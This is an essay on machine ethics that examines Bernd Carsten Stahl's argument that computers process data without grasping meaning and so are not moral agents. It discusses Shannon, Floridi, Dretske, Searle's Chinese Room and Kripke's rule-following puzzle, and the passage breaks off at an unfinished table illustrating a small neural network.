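# Whether computers can capture the meaning of information, and why this matters for machine ethics

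## Stahl's question and his argument in outline

Machine ethics is the study of whether, and how, people can build machines that act morally or reason about morality. Anderson and Anderson, in *Machine Ethics*, contrast it with the older ethics for people who use machines, which makes the user responsible for good conduct. In machine ethics, the machine needs its own principles or a procedure for resolving dilemmas. Much of the field is engineering. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, found 49 papers that together described 48 machines with some ethical theory in their design.

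Building such a machine does not settle whether it is a moral agent, a being that can act rightly or wrongly and be answerable for what it does. Adult humans are the uncontested example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who sees another person drowning. We praise her if she pulls the person out and may blame her if she refuses to help, but we don't praise a lifebelt for its part in a rescue.

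In *Information, Ethics, and Computers* (2004), Bernd Carsten Stahl, a philosopher of computing at De Montfort University in Leicester, argued that computers are not moral agents because they process data without grasping what the data mean. Researchers can work in machine ethics without an opinion on this. In *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006), Allen, Wallach and Smit disagreed about whether a computer with the right program could have a mind. They put off the question of whether a machine can be genuinely ethical and asked only how to get artificial agents to act as if they were moral agents.

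Stahl thought the question was pressing because people already dealt with computers much as they deal with one another. A cash machine or a synthesised voice on a directory enquiry line is autonomous in a modest sense, because it deals with each customer without specific instructions for that exchange. Such systems can also make statements about people, or start actions, that affect those people's rights. Some philosophers, including Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, wanted to count such systems as moral agents. Most of the philosophical tradition reserved moral responsibility for human beings, and some critics feared that blaming machines would give people an excuse to avoid their own responsibility.

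Stahl distinguishes morality from ethics, which everyday speech treats as the same. Morality is the set of norms that guide how people in fact behave, and ethics is the theory of morality and reflection on it. Returning a lost wallet because that is what one does falls under morality, while asking why one ought to return it, and whether the rule still holds if the owner is a thief, is ethics. The distinction raises the questions of whether a computer can act morally and whether it can reflect ethically, and Stahl holds that both abilities depend on information. He notes that a computer could have one without the other. It might produce unassailable ethical arguments and still leave us wondering whether it was a moral agent. He does not pursue this puzzle because it arises for people as well.

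### The machines of the debate

The computers philosophers had in mind between 2000 and 2004 mostly followed rules written by programmers. One of Stahl's two examples of an advanced computer is the Pathfinder robot of the Mars mission, which had to be highly autonomous because nobody could control it in real time. The other is the software bot, for which he cites Miranda Mowbray, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard. *Ethics for Bots* (Mowbray, 2002) described characters in text-only online communities that were controlled by a program rather than a human user. One of them, Gnagna, often stole other users' virtual possessions, and some of the victims thought it was a person and sent it pleading messages. Other bots worked around the clock for their owners in the community's virtual factory. Their earnings increased the money supply until the currency collapsed and the users went back to barter.

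Not all of these programs followed only fixed rules. Gnagna did some automated learning, and its programmer admitted that he did not always know why it acted as it did. But Mowbray addressed her ethical advice to designers, who she said should make a bot easy to reprogramme in an emergency. She doubted that a bot could correct its own behaviour, except for offences such as flooding the screen with messages, because to recognise other offences it would have to tell that it had hurt someone's feelings. Allen and colleagues called the driverless trains of the period "ethically oblivious".

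Colin Allen, a philosopher of mind, helped to start research on machine ethics with a paper in 2000. In an interview that the Austrian Ministry of Defence published in 2010, he recalled that he had begun by asking whether anyone could compute ethical theories such as Kant's or Bentham's. He and Wendell Wallach later called this the top-down approach, in which a theory is encoded and the machine applies it to the case at hand. In the alternative, which Tolmeijer and colleagues call bottom-up, the machine learns from data. Stahl wrote mainly against the top-down approach.

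A language model, the kind of program behind today's chat assistants, works differently. It is a neural network, in effect a vast set of adjustable numbers used to calculate a probability for each possible next piece of a text. Developers do not set those numbers by hand. They run the network over an enormous body of human writing, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error in its predictions of the words that follow. Further training, on example answers and on ratings of the network's output by people or programs, usually produces a system that answers questions, reasons through problems and carries out instructions. No programmer writes a definition of "promise" or a rule about lying for it to look up, although developers may well train it towards written principles. The computation is still entirely mathematical, but the model's handling of moral words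 comes from patterns in what people have written rather than from a theory that somebody encoded, as in the older systems.

### The case most favourable to computers

Stahl tests computers only against what he calls cognitivist ethics, meaning theories on which moral statements can be true or false. This excludes views on which moral disagreement is a matter of taste or personal preference, but includes most of the traditional theories that supply explicit rules for judging actions. He expressly allows for truth that people establish between themselves in discussion, as in the discourse ethics of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, so he is not committed to moral facts that exist independently of anyone's thinking.

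One reason for the restriction is that cognitivist theories tie morality closely to information. If moral statements can be true, then getting morality right seems to be a matter of having the correct information and applying it properly, which people suppose computers are good at. The other reason is tactical. Stahl writes that personal qualities are not necessary for being a moral agent in the "objective" world of cognitivist ethics, so a machine is not ruled out from the start for lacking feelings or a character of its own. If computers fail even under these theories, he sees little hope for them under theories with stricter requirements.

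He then makes the computer's case for it, beginning with utilitarianism, the theory that one should do whatever maximises total utility (roughly, everyone's combined happiness or well-being). Stahl gives no weight to the trivial sense in which a computer can satisfy this simply by functioning, since a working water tap would then be moral too. In the serious version, the machine predicts the situation each available action would produce, estimates how well each person would fare, adds up the estimates and picks the action with the highest total. Gips, in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, describes such a design and locates its ethical component in the evaluation of situations, while granting that predicting the effects of an action is extremely difficult. Allen had hoped that computers could take such calculations further than human brains can, and that clever algorithms might even help to identify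 the utilities, though he also saw the risk of a "computational black hole".

Stahl accepts that computers could help add up utility, but he does not think they solve the theory's older problems: what utility is, how to compare one person's with another's, and how far into the future to count. Any cut-off date is arbitrary, and without one the calculation never ends. Allen and colleagues likewise thought that some central ethical principles might not be effectively computable, because an action's consequences are essentially limitless.

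Immanuel Kant judges an action by its maxim, the rule on which the agent acts, rather than by its result. The agent must be able to will that everyone act on that maxim. Kant's example is lying. A lie works only if people can generally be expected to tell the truth, so the maxim would defeat itself if everyone adopted it. This is at least partly a test of logical consistency, and computers run on logic. *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005) proposes that, on one formal reading of Kant, a machine could sort prospective actions into the forbidden, the permissible and the obligatory by checking their maxims for consistency. Stahl adds two points in the computer's favour. A programmer can make a computer follow certain maxims, which one might treat as its equivalent of a will, and a machine without emotions seems well placed to be impartial.

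For Kant, autonomy is the ability to give oneself the law one follows, and it is far from obvious that a program does this. Two maxims can also both pass the test and still conflict. Stahl mentions these difficulties but does not pursue them, because they are almost as hard to resolve for humans.

By this point Stahl has accepted that a computer can do a good deal of arithmetic and logic. His argument is about the description of the situation that somebody must provide before either can start. The utilitarian sum needs a list of the people affected and what may happen to them, and the Kantian test needs a maxim that states what the agent is doing and why.

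### The five premises

Stahl does not number his premises. Put in order, they are these:

1. Acting morally requires information. The agent needs to know the facts of the situation, the norms that bear on it and the outcomes to expect from its actions.
2. Information is data with meaning. Stahl takes this definition from textbooks of information systems, the discipline that studies how organisations use computers, and he uses it while calling it simplistic.
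3. Rules applied to data do not yield the meaning of a situation, above all which of its facts matter. Someone pushes an old lady off the pavement: was a reckless skater about to hit her, or did the person who pushed her want a lorry to run her over? Any real event has endlessly many features, and Stahl holds that no algorithm can settle in advance which of them are relevant.
4. An agent grasps meaning by being in the situation, with a body, emotions, the ability to learn and a life shared with others.
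5. Present computers lack this.

From these he concludes that computers "in their current form" process only data, and that the name "information processor" overstates what they do. He also concludes that they are not moral agents. He expects them to fail the Moral Turing Test, which counts a machine as a moral agent if judges who discuss morality with it cannot distinguish it from a human being at a rate better than chance. Stahl says that whether a computer could pass is basically an empirical question, but that success seems to him improbable "any time soon".

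The first three premises, if true, are enough to rule out the top-down machine, which applies an encoded theory to a file of facts. They do not rule out a machine that arrives at meaning in another way, such as by learning. Premise 4 rules out all but one of these other ways, and premise 5 adds that no existing computer has taken the one that remains. For the conclusion to cover every present computer, whatever program it runs, the things premise 4 lists must be necessary for grasping meaning.

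Stahl sometimes writes that to understand meaning, one has to be in the world in the sense of the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, that is, practically involved with things and people in a way that makes them matter to one. Elsewhere he is more tentative. He calls Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word lies in its use the "most promising" approach, and says that phenomenology, the tradition to which Heidegger belongs, supplies "part of the answer". He also sees that his own requirement is circular, since one must understand what moral discussion means to take part in it, and must take part in it to understand what it means. Human beings get into the circle by growing up among others who are already in it, and he thinks a computer would have to go through something similar.

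### What Stahl leaves open

Stahl says that his argument concerns the current state of computing. A fundamental argument would have to show that computers will never understand meaning, "something that seems quite difficult", and he sees no reason in principle why a computer could not become a moral agent. He notes that robotics research was moving from abstract models towards embodied machines that interact with their surroundings, and that it already incorporated some of the conditions he had named. However, he sees no strong hope of success in the foreseeable future. Even if a computer passed the Moral Turing Test, he thinks it would take "another debate" to work out what this implied about the machine's moral status.

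Early in the paper, Stahl treats whether computers can be moral agents and whether they can be subjects of responsibility as a single question. By the end he separates the two, allowing that there may be good reasons to hold computers responsible even if they are not moral agents. In *Responsible computers?* (2006), he developed this idea as "quasi-responsibility". On his account, people ascribe responsibility to bring about a socially desirable result, chiefly by attaching sanctions to what was done. They could do the same with a computer without asking whether it has the freedom, intentions or emotions that philosophers usually require of a responsible subject.

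His example is the planning software that a large multinational company runs on. Such a system can lead to people losing their jobs, and it is usually too complex for anyone to trace its effects to an individual. Holding the system quasi-responsible might mean blaming it, making it financially liable, or banning its use. The consequences would then reach managers, shareholders, users and developers, and Stahl insists that quasi-responsibility must not become a general excuse for them. He keeps to his earlier verdict on computers, and still lists their inability to "really understand human beings" among the reasons they fail the traditional conditions of responsibility, citing his own 2004 paper.

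## Data, information and meaning

Stahl starts from the claims that acting morally requires information and that information is data with meaning. The second claim would seem odd to communications engineers, who have measured information since the 1940s without considering its meaning.

### Shannon's measure

The measure comes from Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), he described the basic problem of communication as reproducing at one point a message selected at another. He granted that messages often have meaning but called this "irrelevant to the engineering problem". A telegraph must carry any message a customer hands in, so its designer needs to know only which messages are possible and how probable each one is.

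Suppose a source can send n different messages, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. Shannon measures the uncertainty about which one will come by the entropy,

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ),

which gives a result in bits. One bit is what a relay with two stable positions can store. H is zero if one message is certain to come. It is greatest if all the messages are equally likely, when it equals log₂ n, so that a choice among sixteen equally likely messages amounts to four bits. Shannon proved that, apart from the choice of unit, no other formula meets three conditions. The measure should vary smoothly with the probabilities, it should grow with the number of equally likely messages, and splitting one choice into two successive choices should not change the total.

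Suppose a hospital system sends the operating theatre one of two reports, "the patient consented" or "the patient refused". If they are equally likely, H = −(½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½) = 1, and either report carries one bit of information, although the first allows the surgeon to operate and the second forbids it. If nine patients in ten consent, H falls to about 0.47 bits. A refusal then carries about 3.3 bits and a consent about 0.15, but only because refusals are rarer. If nine in ten refused, the two figures would be swapped.

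*The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon and Weaver, 1949) reprinted Shannon's paper with an essay in which Warren Weaver warned readers not to confuse information with meaning. He pointed out that if the only possible messages are the whole King James Bible and the word "Yes", choosing between them involves a single bit, which strictly belongs to the choice and not to either message. Weaver separated the technical problem of transmitting symbols accurately from the problems of whether they convey the intended meaning and whether they affect the receiver's conduct as intended. He thought Shannon's results bore on all three problems, since a line that garbles "refused" cannot convey a refusal. But a surgeon cannot learn what to do from the amount of information alone, and Stahl objects to the habit in computing and business of treating information as a quantity.

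### Truth and reliability

In 1952 the philosophers Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap proposed a way to measure what a sentence says. On their measure, a sentence contains more information the less likely it is to be true, because it then rules out more possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) explains that this has the awkward result of giving contradictions infinite information, since a sentence like "The patient consented and did not consent" rules out every possibility. *Floridi's Semantic Information Revisited* (De Medeiros, 2026) lists this paradox among the problems that motivated Luciano Floridi's theory.

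In *Is Semantic Information Meaningful Data?*, Floridi (2005) starts from the same textbook definition as Stahl, that information is data plus meaning, and argues that it is too loose. He treats a datum as a difference, such as a black dot on white paper. In his account, information about the world consists of data that follow the rules of a code, have meaning and are true. He compares "false information" to a "false constable", who is not a constable. On this view, a record marked "consented" when the patient refused contains misinformation about her decision, not information.

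Some theorists reject the truth condition and let a false statement count as information if it comes close enough to the truth. Floridi himself allows that falsehoods can be useful. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 200 people are going to attend an event. A forecast of 201 is false, but it helps the caterer more than the true forecast of "between 100 and 200".

The disagreement bears on Stahl's claim that acting morally requires information. A surgeon who operates relying on a well-forged consent form has, by Floridi's definition, no information about the patient's consent. She is still a moral agent, and most people would blame the forger. Few people would dispute that a moral agent needs a reasonable grasp of the facts, the norms and the likely outcomes. At one point, however, Stahl asks for "a complete understanding of the information at hand", which no human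 being has.

The American philosopher Fred Dretske also ties information to truth, but he starts from signals rather than sentences. By the definition in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983), a signal r carries the information that s is F if the probability that s is F is 1 given r and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given only what the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if its reading leaves no chance that the tank is empty. The link must also be lawful rather than coincidental. A ringing telephone carries the information that someone has dialled its number, but no information about another telephone that happens to be ringing at the same moment.

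A tick in the hospital's consent box must depend on the patient's consent to carry the information that she consented. If a clerk ticks every box out of habit, the tick doesn't carry that information, even when the patient did consent.

Dretske requires a probability of 1 partly because information would otherwise be lost in copying. If each copy in a chain were only 91 per cent reliable, the last could fall below any threshold, even though no single step had failed. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thought this requirement was a mistake, but not one that ruined Dretske's general plan.

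Dretske calls information "the raw material out of which minds were manufactured". Computers, gauges and neurons can all carry it, whether or not anyone notices. He objects to the opposite view, that minds create information by interpreting meaningless events, because it assumes the ability to interpret, which a theory of the mind should explain.

But he does not equate information with meaning. If Herman says he won't come to a party, his words mean only that he won't come, although they may also carry the information that he dislikes the host or that he speaks English. Words also keep their meaning when people use them wrongly. Somebody who mistakes fog for smoke and shouts "Smoke!" has said something false, but only because the word still means smoke.

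If small dogs sometimes cause a person to think "cat", a reliable link between a sign and a thing does not explain why the thought means *cat* rather than *cat or small dog*. Dretske answered that an internal structure acquires, through learning, the job of carrying one kind of information, and that a belief is false when the structure does this job badly. Jerry Fodor, another American philosopher, answered that dogs can trigger the thought only because cats do, while cats would trigger it even if dogs never did. Both proposals have critics. As they stand, neither requires the thinker to be human or alive for a thought to have meaning.

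Computers routinely process information on Shannon's and Dretske's accounts, and can at least store and transmit it on Floridi's. Stahl's remark that computers are not really information processors depends on his own definition of information. He needs a further reason to think that the meaning in "data with meaning" must be meaning for the machine. Dretske (1986) came close to Stahl on this point in *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, where he denied that computers deal with information in the true sense, because symbols would first have to matter to whatever is manipulating them.

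### The stone and the crown

Stahl objects that the textbook definition treats data as facts that are simply there. Students learn how a computer turns sales figures into a readable chart, but someone first had to decide to record sales and not, say, the mood of the customers. Before anyone speaks of data, people have already selected a few features of the situation and left out the rest. A consent form, for example, has room for a signature and a date but usually not for whether the patient was too frightened to refuse.

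He also argues that information helps to make the reality it describes. In his view, a stone becomes a stone only when someone perceives it as one. A caveman or a monkey may have no word for the stone, but each has the information that it will serve as a weapon or a tool. Similarly, an altar or a crown is useful only together with information about what it means.

The crown is a better example than the stone, because it is a sign of royal office only if people take it as one. A falling stone injures the person it hits, however anyone perceives it, and Stahl expects some readers to reject his view of natural facts. His argument about morality does not depend on that view, since much of what matters morally resembles the crown. A promise, a debt or a patient's consent exists only because people recognise such things.

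Stahl admits that his account looks circular, since people create the information that makes up their reality and then use that reality to judge whether the information is true. He identifies this with the hermeneutic circle, the idea that one understands the parts of a text or practice through the whole, and vice versa. People normally manage well enough inside the circle, but he says computers are not part of it, and this may be why they have a problem with meaning. Pietarinen argues similarly, against Floridi, that information is a property of signs linked with the minds that interpret them.

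It is less clear now than in 2004 that computers stand outside the reality that people share. A bank balance is a social fact, like a crown, and today it consists largely of entries that computers make and change without anyone looking at them. Stahl could reply that the entries count as money only because people treat them as money. This seems right, but it narrows his claim. On this reply, computers may help to maintain the shared reality, but they do not take anything *as* money or as a crown. Whether that is true depends on what it means to take something as something.

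### Carrying, using and grasping meaning

"Computers cannot capture meaning" can express at least three claims, depending on what "capture" means, and some may be true while others are false. Something can carry meaning, by meaning something to a reader; use meaning, by responding correctly to what signs mean; or grasp meaning, by understanding it.

If "capture" means "carry", it is false that computers cannot capture the meaning of information. Floridi points out that Egyptian hieroglyphs had a meaning even when nobody could read them. The Rosetta Stone gave scholars access to that meaning without adding to it. The files on a hospital's server have a meaning in the same way. But carrying meaning does not require understanding it. Sloman observes in *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* that filing cabinets also contain information and understand nothing.

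Researchers can test whether a machine uses meaning by changing what a message means while keeping most of its words, or by changing the words while keeping the meaning, and then checking whether the response follows the meaning. "The patient refused to withdraw her consent" contains the word "refused", but the patient still consents, so the surgeon may proceed. A program that searches for that word will wrongly classify this as a refusal of surgery. A program that reads a yes-or-no consent field will get it right, but it will miss an answer written in the margin.

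Statistics about words do not guarantee success either. Shannon generated text by picking each word according to how often it follows the one before. Some phrases were plausible, such as "attack on an English writer", but the passage as a whole made no sense. Language models have far more training and calculate their probabilities from far longer stretches of text, and they can usually produce the right answer about what the surgeon should do in each of these cases. Their errors have to be measured, and a given system is likely to use some meanings well and others badly.

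Philosophers who agree about what a machine can do can still disagree about whether it grasps meaning. Soeffner (2023), in *Meaning–thinking–AI*, accepts that software can produce semantically correct content but denies that it experiences anything as meaningful. He understands meaning in the broad sense of the German word *Sinn*, which covers sensation, feeling, direction and purpose as well as what a word stands for. He also proposes a "reverse Turing test", in which he concludes that a theory of thinking has left something out whenever software does what the theory says thinking consists of. The test assumes that the software is not thinking, so it cannot be evidence that it isn't. Sloman, by contrast, holds that even ordinary computers show a significant part of what makes up human understanding. He considers arguments over whether they *really* understand to be arguments about a definition,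 though he thinks an ethical question remains.

Stahl's argument depends on the claim that computers cannot grasp meaning. Computers clearly carry meaning, and if he objected only that they use it badly, a better program would overcome the objection.

### Original and derived meaning

A small cross on a map means a church because mapmakers put it there for that purpose and readers take it that way. Its meaning is derived, because it comes from the people who use it. A walker's belief that there is a church ahead seems different, because nobody has to interpret it for it to be about the church. Philosophers therefore say that the belief has original meaning. A philosophy course at Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi teaches this as a distinction in "aboutness", which mental states have originally and sentences only derivatively.

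Stahl can use the distinction to describe what computers lack. The word "refused" in the hospital's database refers to a refusal only because the staff use it that way. If everything in a computer gets its meaning from people in this way, none of it means anything to the computer. The philosopher John Searle argued for this conclusion with his Chinese Room, a thought experiment about following rules for symbols one cannot read.

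The American philosopher Daniel Dennett replied that evolved creatures are no different in kind. He described a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. If it receives a Panamanian coin of the same size and weight, it enters its "quarter" state and, by its designers' standards, makes a mistake. If its owners move it to Panama to collect the local coins, the same internal state correctly registers the Panamanian coin. The state's meaning depends on the machine's function, and nothing inside the machine determines it. Dennett thought the same was true of a frog's eye and a human brain, whose states acquired their functions through natural selection. Human meaning would then also be derived, though from natural selection, which has no intentions.

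The obvious reply is that natural selection is not a reader or user who could supply a meaning, so any meaning a frog's states have must be the frog's own. This is a fair point, but defenders of machines can use it too. If a history of selection can give states a meaning without anyone interpreting them, a history of training might do the same. No programmer decided what each number in a language model stands for, and in this respect the model is less like a map than Stahl's computers were. However, human writers had already given meaning to the words it learned from.

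Dennett's argument therefore casts doubt on a sharp distinction between lent and original meaning. It does not show that any computer understands what it processes, nor does it settle what connects a sign to the thing it is about, which is known as the grounding problem.

### Two objections to Stahl

A single neuron receives chemical and electrical signals and either fires or does not, without understanding a concept such as consent. If processing signals without meaning rules out understanding, it seems to rule out understanding in brains as well as in computers. Stahl comes close to this problem when he asks how human beings gain access to the meaning of what they sense. His answer is socialisation and learning.

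Beckermann, in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen* ("Understanding Meaning as a Mark of the Mental"), makes a similar point about whole persons. Dretske had claimed elsewhere that people respond to the meaning of symbols, while animals and machines respond only to the symbols themselves. Beckermann answers that a symbol's meaning is not one of the properties through which it causes anything, even in human beings. When a surgeon reads "refused", ink and light affect her eyes, and what happens next depends on her.

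Stahl's best reply is that he never located understanding in neurons. A person can understand even though none of her cells does, just as a crowd can surround a building even though no single member can. Understanding depends on how the whole person has learned and lives. This reply works, but it means Stahl can no longer argue that a computer fails to grasp meaning because its parts only shuffle signals. His case now depends on what he says the whole machine lacks, such as a body and a shared life.

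The other objection concerns moral truth. Stahl considers only theories on which moral statements can be true or false, yet he also writes that the moral quality of an action "depends not on any objective criteria but is a social construction". If there are no objective criteria, it is unclear what could make a moral statement true.

Stahl answers that truth can be something people establish between themselves. For example, "White is in check" is true or false even though people invented chess. For Habermas, roughly, a moral norm is valid if everyone it affects could accept it in a discussion free of coercion. Stahl leaves open whether moral truth is the same kind of truth as truth about facts. A moral statement could be correct or mistaken on either view, so he does not need to decide and does not contradict himself.

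However, he overreaches in claiming that his point applies to every cognitivist theory. A classical utilitarian thinks that pushing an old lady under a lorry is wrong because of the suffering it causes, whatever her society has constructed. "Social construction" also covers agreements that Habermas would reject. For example, a slave-owning society may agree that slavery is right without giving the slaves a free say.

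Even if moral truths depend on agreement, a computer might still be able to know them. An anthropologist can correctly report who is king in a society, and what his subjects owe him, though she had no part in making its customs. A machine that takes no part in moral discussion might likewise state correctly what the participants have agreed, or even what they would agree in a fair discussion. Stahl would say that a moral agent has to take part in the discussion, not just state its result. Even if he is right, the anthropologist's case shows that one can know such truths without having helped to establish them.

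## Following rules and understanding

According to Stahl, a subject that processes information "needs more than mathematical rules". He partly means that rules cannot pick out the relevant facts of a situation, which is a separate problem. He also makes the broader claim that a system can never get from data to their meaning by applying mathematical rules. If that is true, it seems that no digital computer could capture the meaning of information, whatever its program.

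### What it is for a computer to follow a rule

Suppose a very simple program tells a surgeon whether she may operate. All its moral knowledge is in a table with two rows:

| Entry in the consent field | Answer |
|---|---|
| CONSENTED | You may operate. |
| REFUSED | You must not operate. |

When the surgeon asks about a patient whose record contains the entry REFUSED, the program takes these steps:

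1. It copies the entry into its memory, where each letter is a number. In the usual code R is 82 and E is 69.
2. It compares the first number with the first number in the top row. C is 67, so the two differ, and the program moves to the next row.
3. It compares the entry with that row, number by number: 82, 69, 70, 85, 83, 69, 68. All seven match.
4. It sends the text stored beside that row to the screen.

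The answer is correct, but no step depends on what a refusal is. If a programmer replaced REFUSED with XQZZ in both the record and the table, the program would run as before. If she swapped the two answers by mistake, it would approve surgery on everyone who had refused, and would still run without error. Philosophers call such operations formal, because they depend only on the shape of the symbols. A bigger program might add up utilities or check maxims for consistency, but each of its steps would still be formal.

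### The Chinese Room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, asked whether formal operations could amount to understanding. His example was software that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but a program of Schank's type can answer "no" because it contains a representation of what people know about restaurants. Supporters of what Searle called strong AI held that such a program literally understands the story. Searle did not object to weak AI, which treats the computer only as a tool for studying the mind.

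Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English that tells him which shapes to hand out in response to others. Unknown to him, one batch is a story about hamburgers, another is a list of questions, and the shapes he hands out are the answers. Eventually the rulebook becomes so good, and he becomes so quick at using it, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. Yet he still doesn't know what any of the writing is about.

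The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning like this:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

In 1984 Searle gave a more general version of the argument. He argued that programs are purely formal, or syntactic, while human minds have contents, since their thoughts are about things. Syntax is not the same as content and is not enough to produce it, so no program is enough by itself to produce a mind. The Chinese room thought experiment supports the premise that syntax is not enough. Searle still held that machines can think, because he regarded human beings as machines that do so thanks to causal powers of the brain that a program alone lacks.

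The philosopher David Chalmers parodied the general version of Searle's argument: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so nobody can make a cake by carrying out a recipe. The parody works because a cook acts on real ingredients, and a running computer is also a physical object whose states cause one another. But Searle can answer that the man in the room also carries out the program and gains no understanding from it, so the dispute still depends on what happens in the room.

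According to the systems reply, Searle plays only the part of the computer's processor, and the understanding belongs to the whole system, including the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols. Searle answered that he could memorise all of this and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. He added that his stomach can also be described as processing information, and that the systems reply gives no principled reason to deny that the stomach understands.

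Jack Copeland, a philosopher of computing, rejected the inference that if the man does not understand Chinese, nothing inside him does. Parts of our brains may solve the equations for catching a cricket ball, though most of us could not solve them ourselves. David Cole, another philosopher, pointed out that people outside could ask in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not describe Searle, and his beliefs and memories would play no part in producing them. If anyone in the room understands Chinese, it is someone other than Searle, so his ignorance is poor evidence that nobody does. Copeland and Cole have found a gap in the argument. But the only reason this gives us to think that something else in the room understands is that the answers are good, and Searle's example was meant to cast doubt on that kind of evidence.

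Defenders of the robot reply concede that a computer shut in a room understands nothing, but propose that it could understand if it were put in a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle noted that this admits that handling symbols is not enough. He then imagined his room inside the robot's head. Some of the Chinese symbols would now come from the camera and others would move the legs, but he would know neither fact and would only have more symbols to handle. Jerry Fodor objected that a man shuffling paper is the wrong kind of link between a camera and a symbol, but that this does not show that every link would be wrong.

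### Where Stahl differs from Searle

Stahl bases his argument on Wittgenstein's view of meaning as use, not on the Chinese Room. He infers that a computer would have to take part in using and developing a language to understand it. Like Searle, he thinks a machine could produce moral statements without understanding them, and he criticises Allen and colleagues for assuming otherwise.

However, Searle assumes that his imaginary program converses flawlessly and still denies that it understands, so better answers would not change his mind. Stahl expects only the computers of his day to fail in conversation, and he does not claim that computation can never suffice.

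They also give different accounts of what the man in the room lacks. Searle contrasted the Chinese symbols with English words, whose meanings he knew, and in later work tied understanding to consciousness. If meaning is use, the man lacks experience of using Chinese, such as ordering a hamburger, sending one back, or having a waiter correct his choice of word. The philosopher Tim Crane argued that if Searle memorised the rules and then lived among Chinese speakers, he would soon realise what the symbols mean.

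Stahl therefore needs a reason to think that rules cannot supply this kind of use. Wittgenstein's discussion of rule-following seems to offer one.

### Plus and quus

Wittgenstein discusses rule-following mainly in sections 185 to 242 of his *Philosophical Investigations*. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) explains his argument that if following a rule only meant interpreting it, any action would agree with the rule under some interpretation. For example, hospital visitors follow an arrow on the wall by walking towards its point, but nothing in the drawing rules out walking towards its tail. The hospital could add a notice explaining how to read arrows, but someone could misread the notice, and a second notice explaining the first would have the same problem.

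The American philosopher Saul Kripke turned this into a puzzle about arithmetic in 1982. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, present it with his numbers. Imagine a pupil who has done many sums, but never with a number as large as 57. She now has to work out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic says that the answer should have been 5, because by "plus" she has always meant *quus*:

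x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

If a pupil has only added numbers below 57, her sums fit "quus" as well as they fit addition. Quus is a rule that gives the same answers as addition when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about the pupil makes it true that she meant addition, though he accepts that 68 and 57 add up to 125.

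She might say that she was following an instruction, such as to count out two heaps and then count them together. But she has also used "count" only finitely often, so the sceptic can give that word a deviant meaning. Or she might say that she was always disposed to answer 125. Barman and colleagues reply on the sceptic's behalf that this only moves the question to how she knows that her disposition was for plus and not for quus. A disposition also includes a person's mistakes. If she regularly forgets to carry the one, her answer is wrong even though she is disposed to give it.

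On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein accepts that no fact inside the pupil makes 125 the correct answer. It is correct because of a shared practice in which people train one another, largely agree, and correct anyone who answers 5. Many philosophers doubt that this is what Wittgenstein meant, or that it solves the puzzle, since a whole community's past sums are finite too. But whether or not the solution works, stating a rule, even very carefully, does not fix how to apply it.

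This seems to be just what Stahl needs against the top-down machine, and Badea and Artus (2021) use it against such machines in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*. They argue that a machine can always find a reading of a moral rule that fits its wording but that we would reject. One of their examples, however, involves people rather than machines. American football players once linked arms in a V-shaped wedge in front of the ball carrier and charged down the field. No rule forbade this, but it was dangerous and dull, so the rules changed. Badea and Artus conclude that people read the rules of games, tax codes and morality in the light of values that no further rule can capture. They recommend building machines around values, though a word like "honesty" seems as open to readings we would reject as any rule.

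The football players show why the argument applies to people as well as computers. If stated rules do not fix their own application, they don't do so for people either, yet people add, keep promises and respect refusals. Something other than inner rules must explain how they do this. To conclude that computers are worse off than people, Stahl therefore has to say that people have something else, such as training and a place in a communal practice, and that computers lack it. The conclusion does not follow just from the claims that computers have only rules and that rules do not determine meaning.

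*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that a machine may produce all the right sums without following the rule of addition, because following a rule means belonging to a practice in which others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. For example, a pocket calculator that displays eight digits shows an error message for larger sums. We can't tell from its behaviour alone whether it adds imperfectly or perfectly computes some other function that stops at eight digits. We call it an imperfect adder because people built it to add.

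The case is less clear for machines that learn from one another. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes artificial agents that began without a language and developed a shared code through reinforcement learning (training by reward). The code had regular uses and public standards of correctness. The paper concludes that whether the agents follow the code's rules or merely act in accord with them depends on one's philosophical commitments. Coordinating successfully on a task would not be enough to count as following rules by the standard of *Asymmetric Communication*, because a participant in a practice can also be asked to justify what it did.

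### Rules that nobody wrote

A programmer wrote the moral rule in the table program, but the rules in a language model are different. Here is a network small enough to work through by hand. It receives two numbers. The first is 1 if the word "refused" occurs in a patient's record and 0 if not, and the second is set the same way for "withdraw". The network adds them. Unit A outputs 1 if the total is above 0.5, and unit B outputs 1 if it is above 1.5; otherwise each outputs 0. The network then subtracts B's output from A's and advises against surgery if the result is above 0.5.

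| Sentence in the record | A | B | A − B | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
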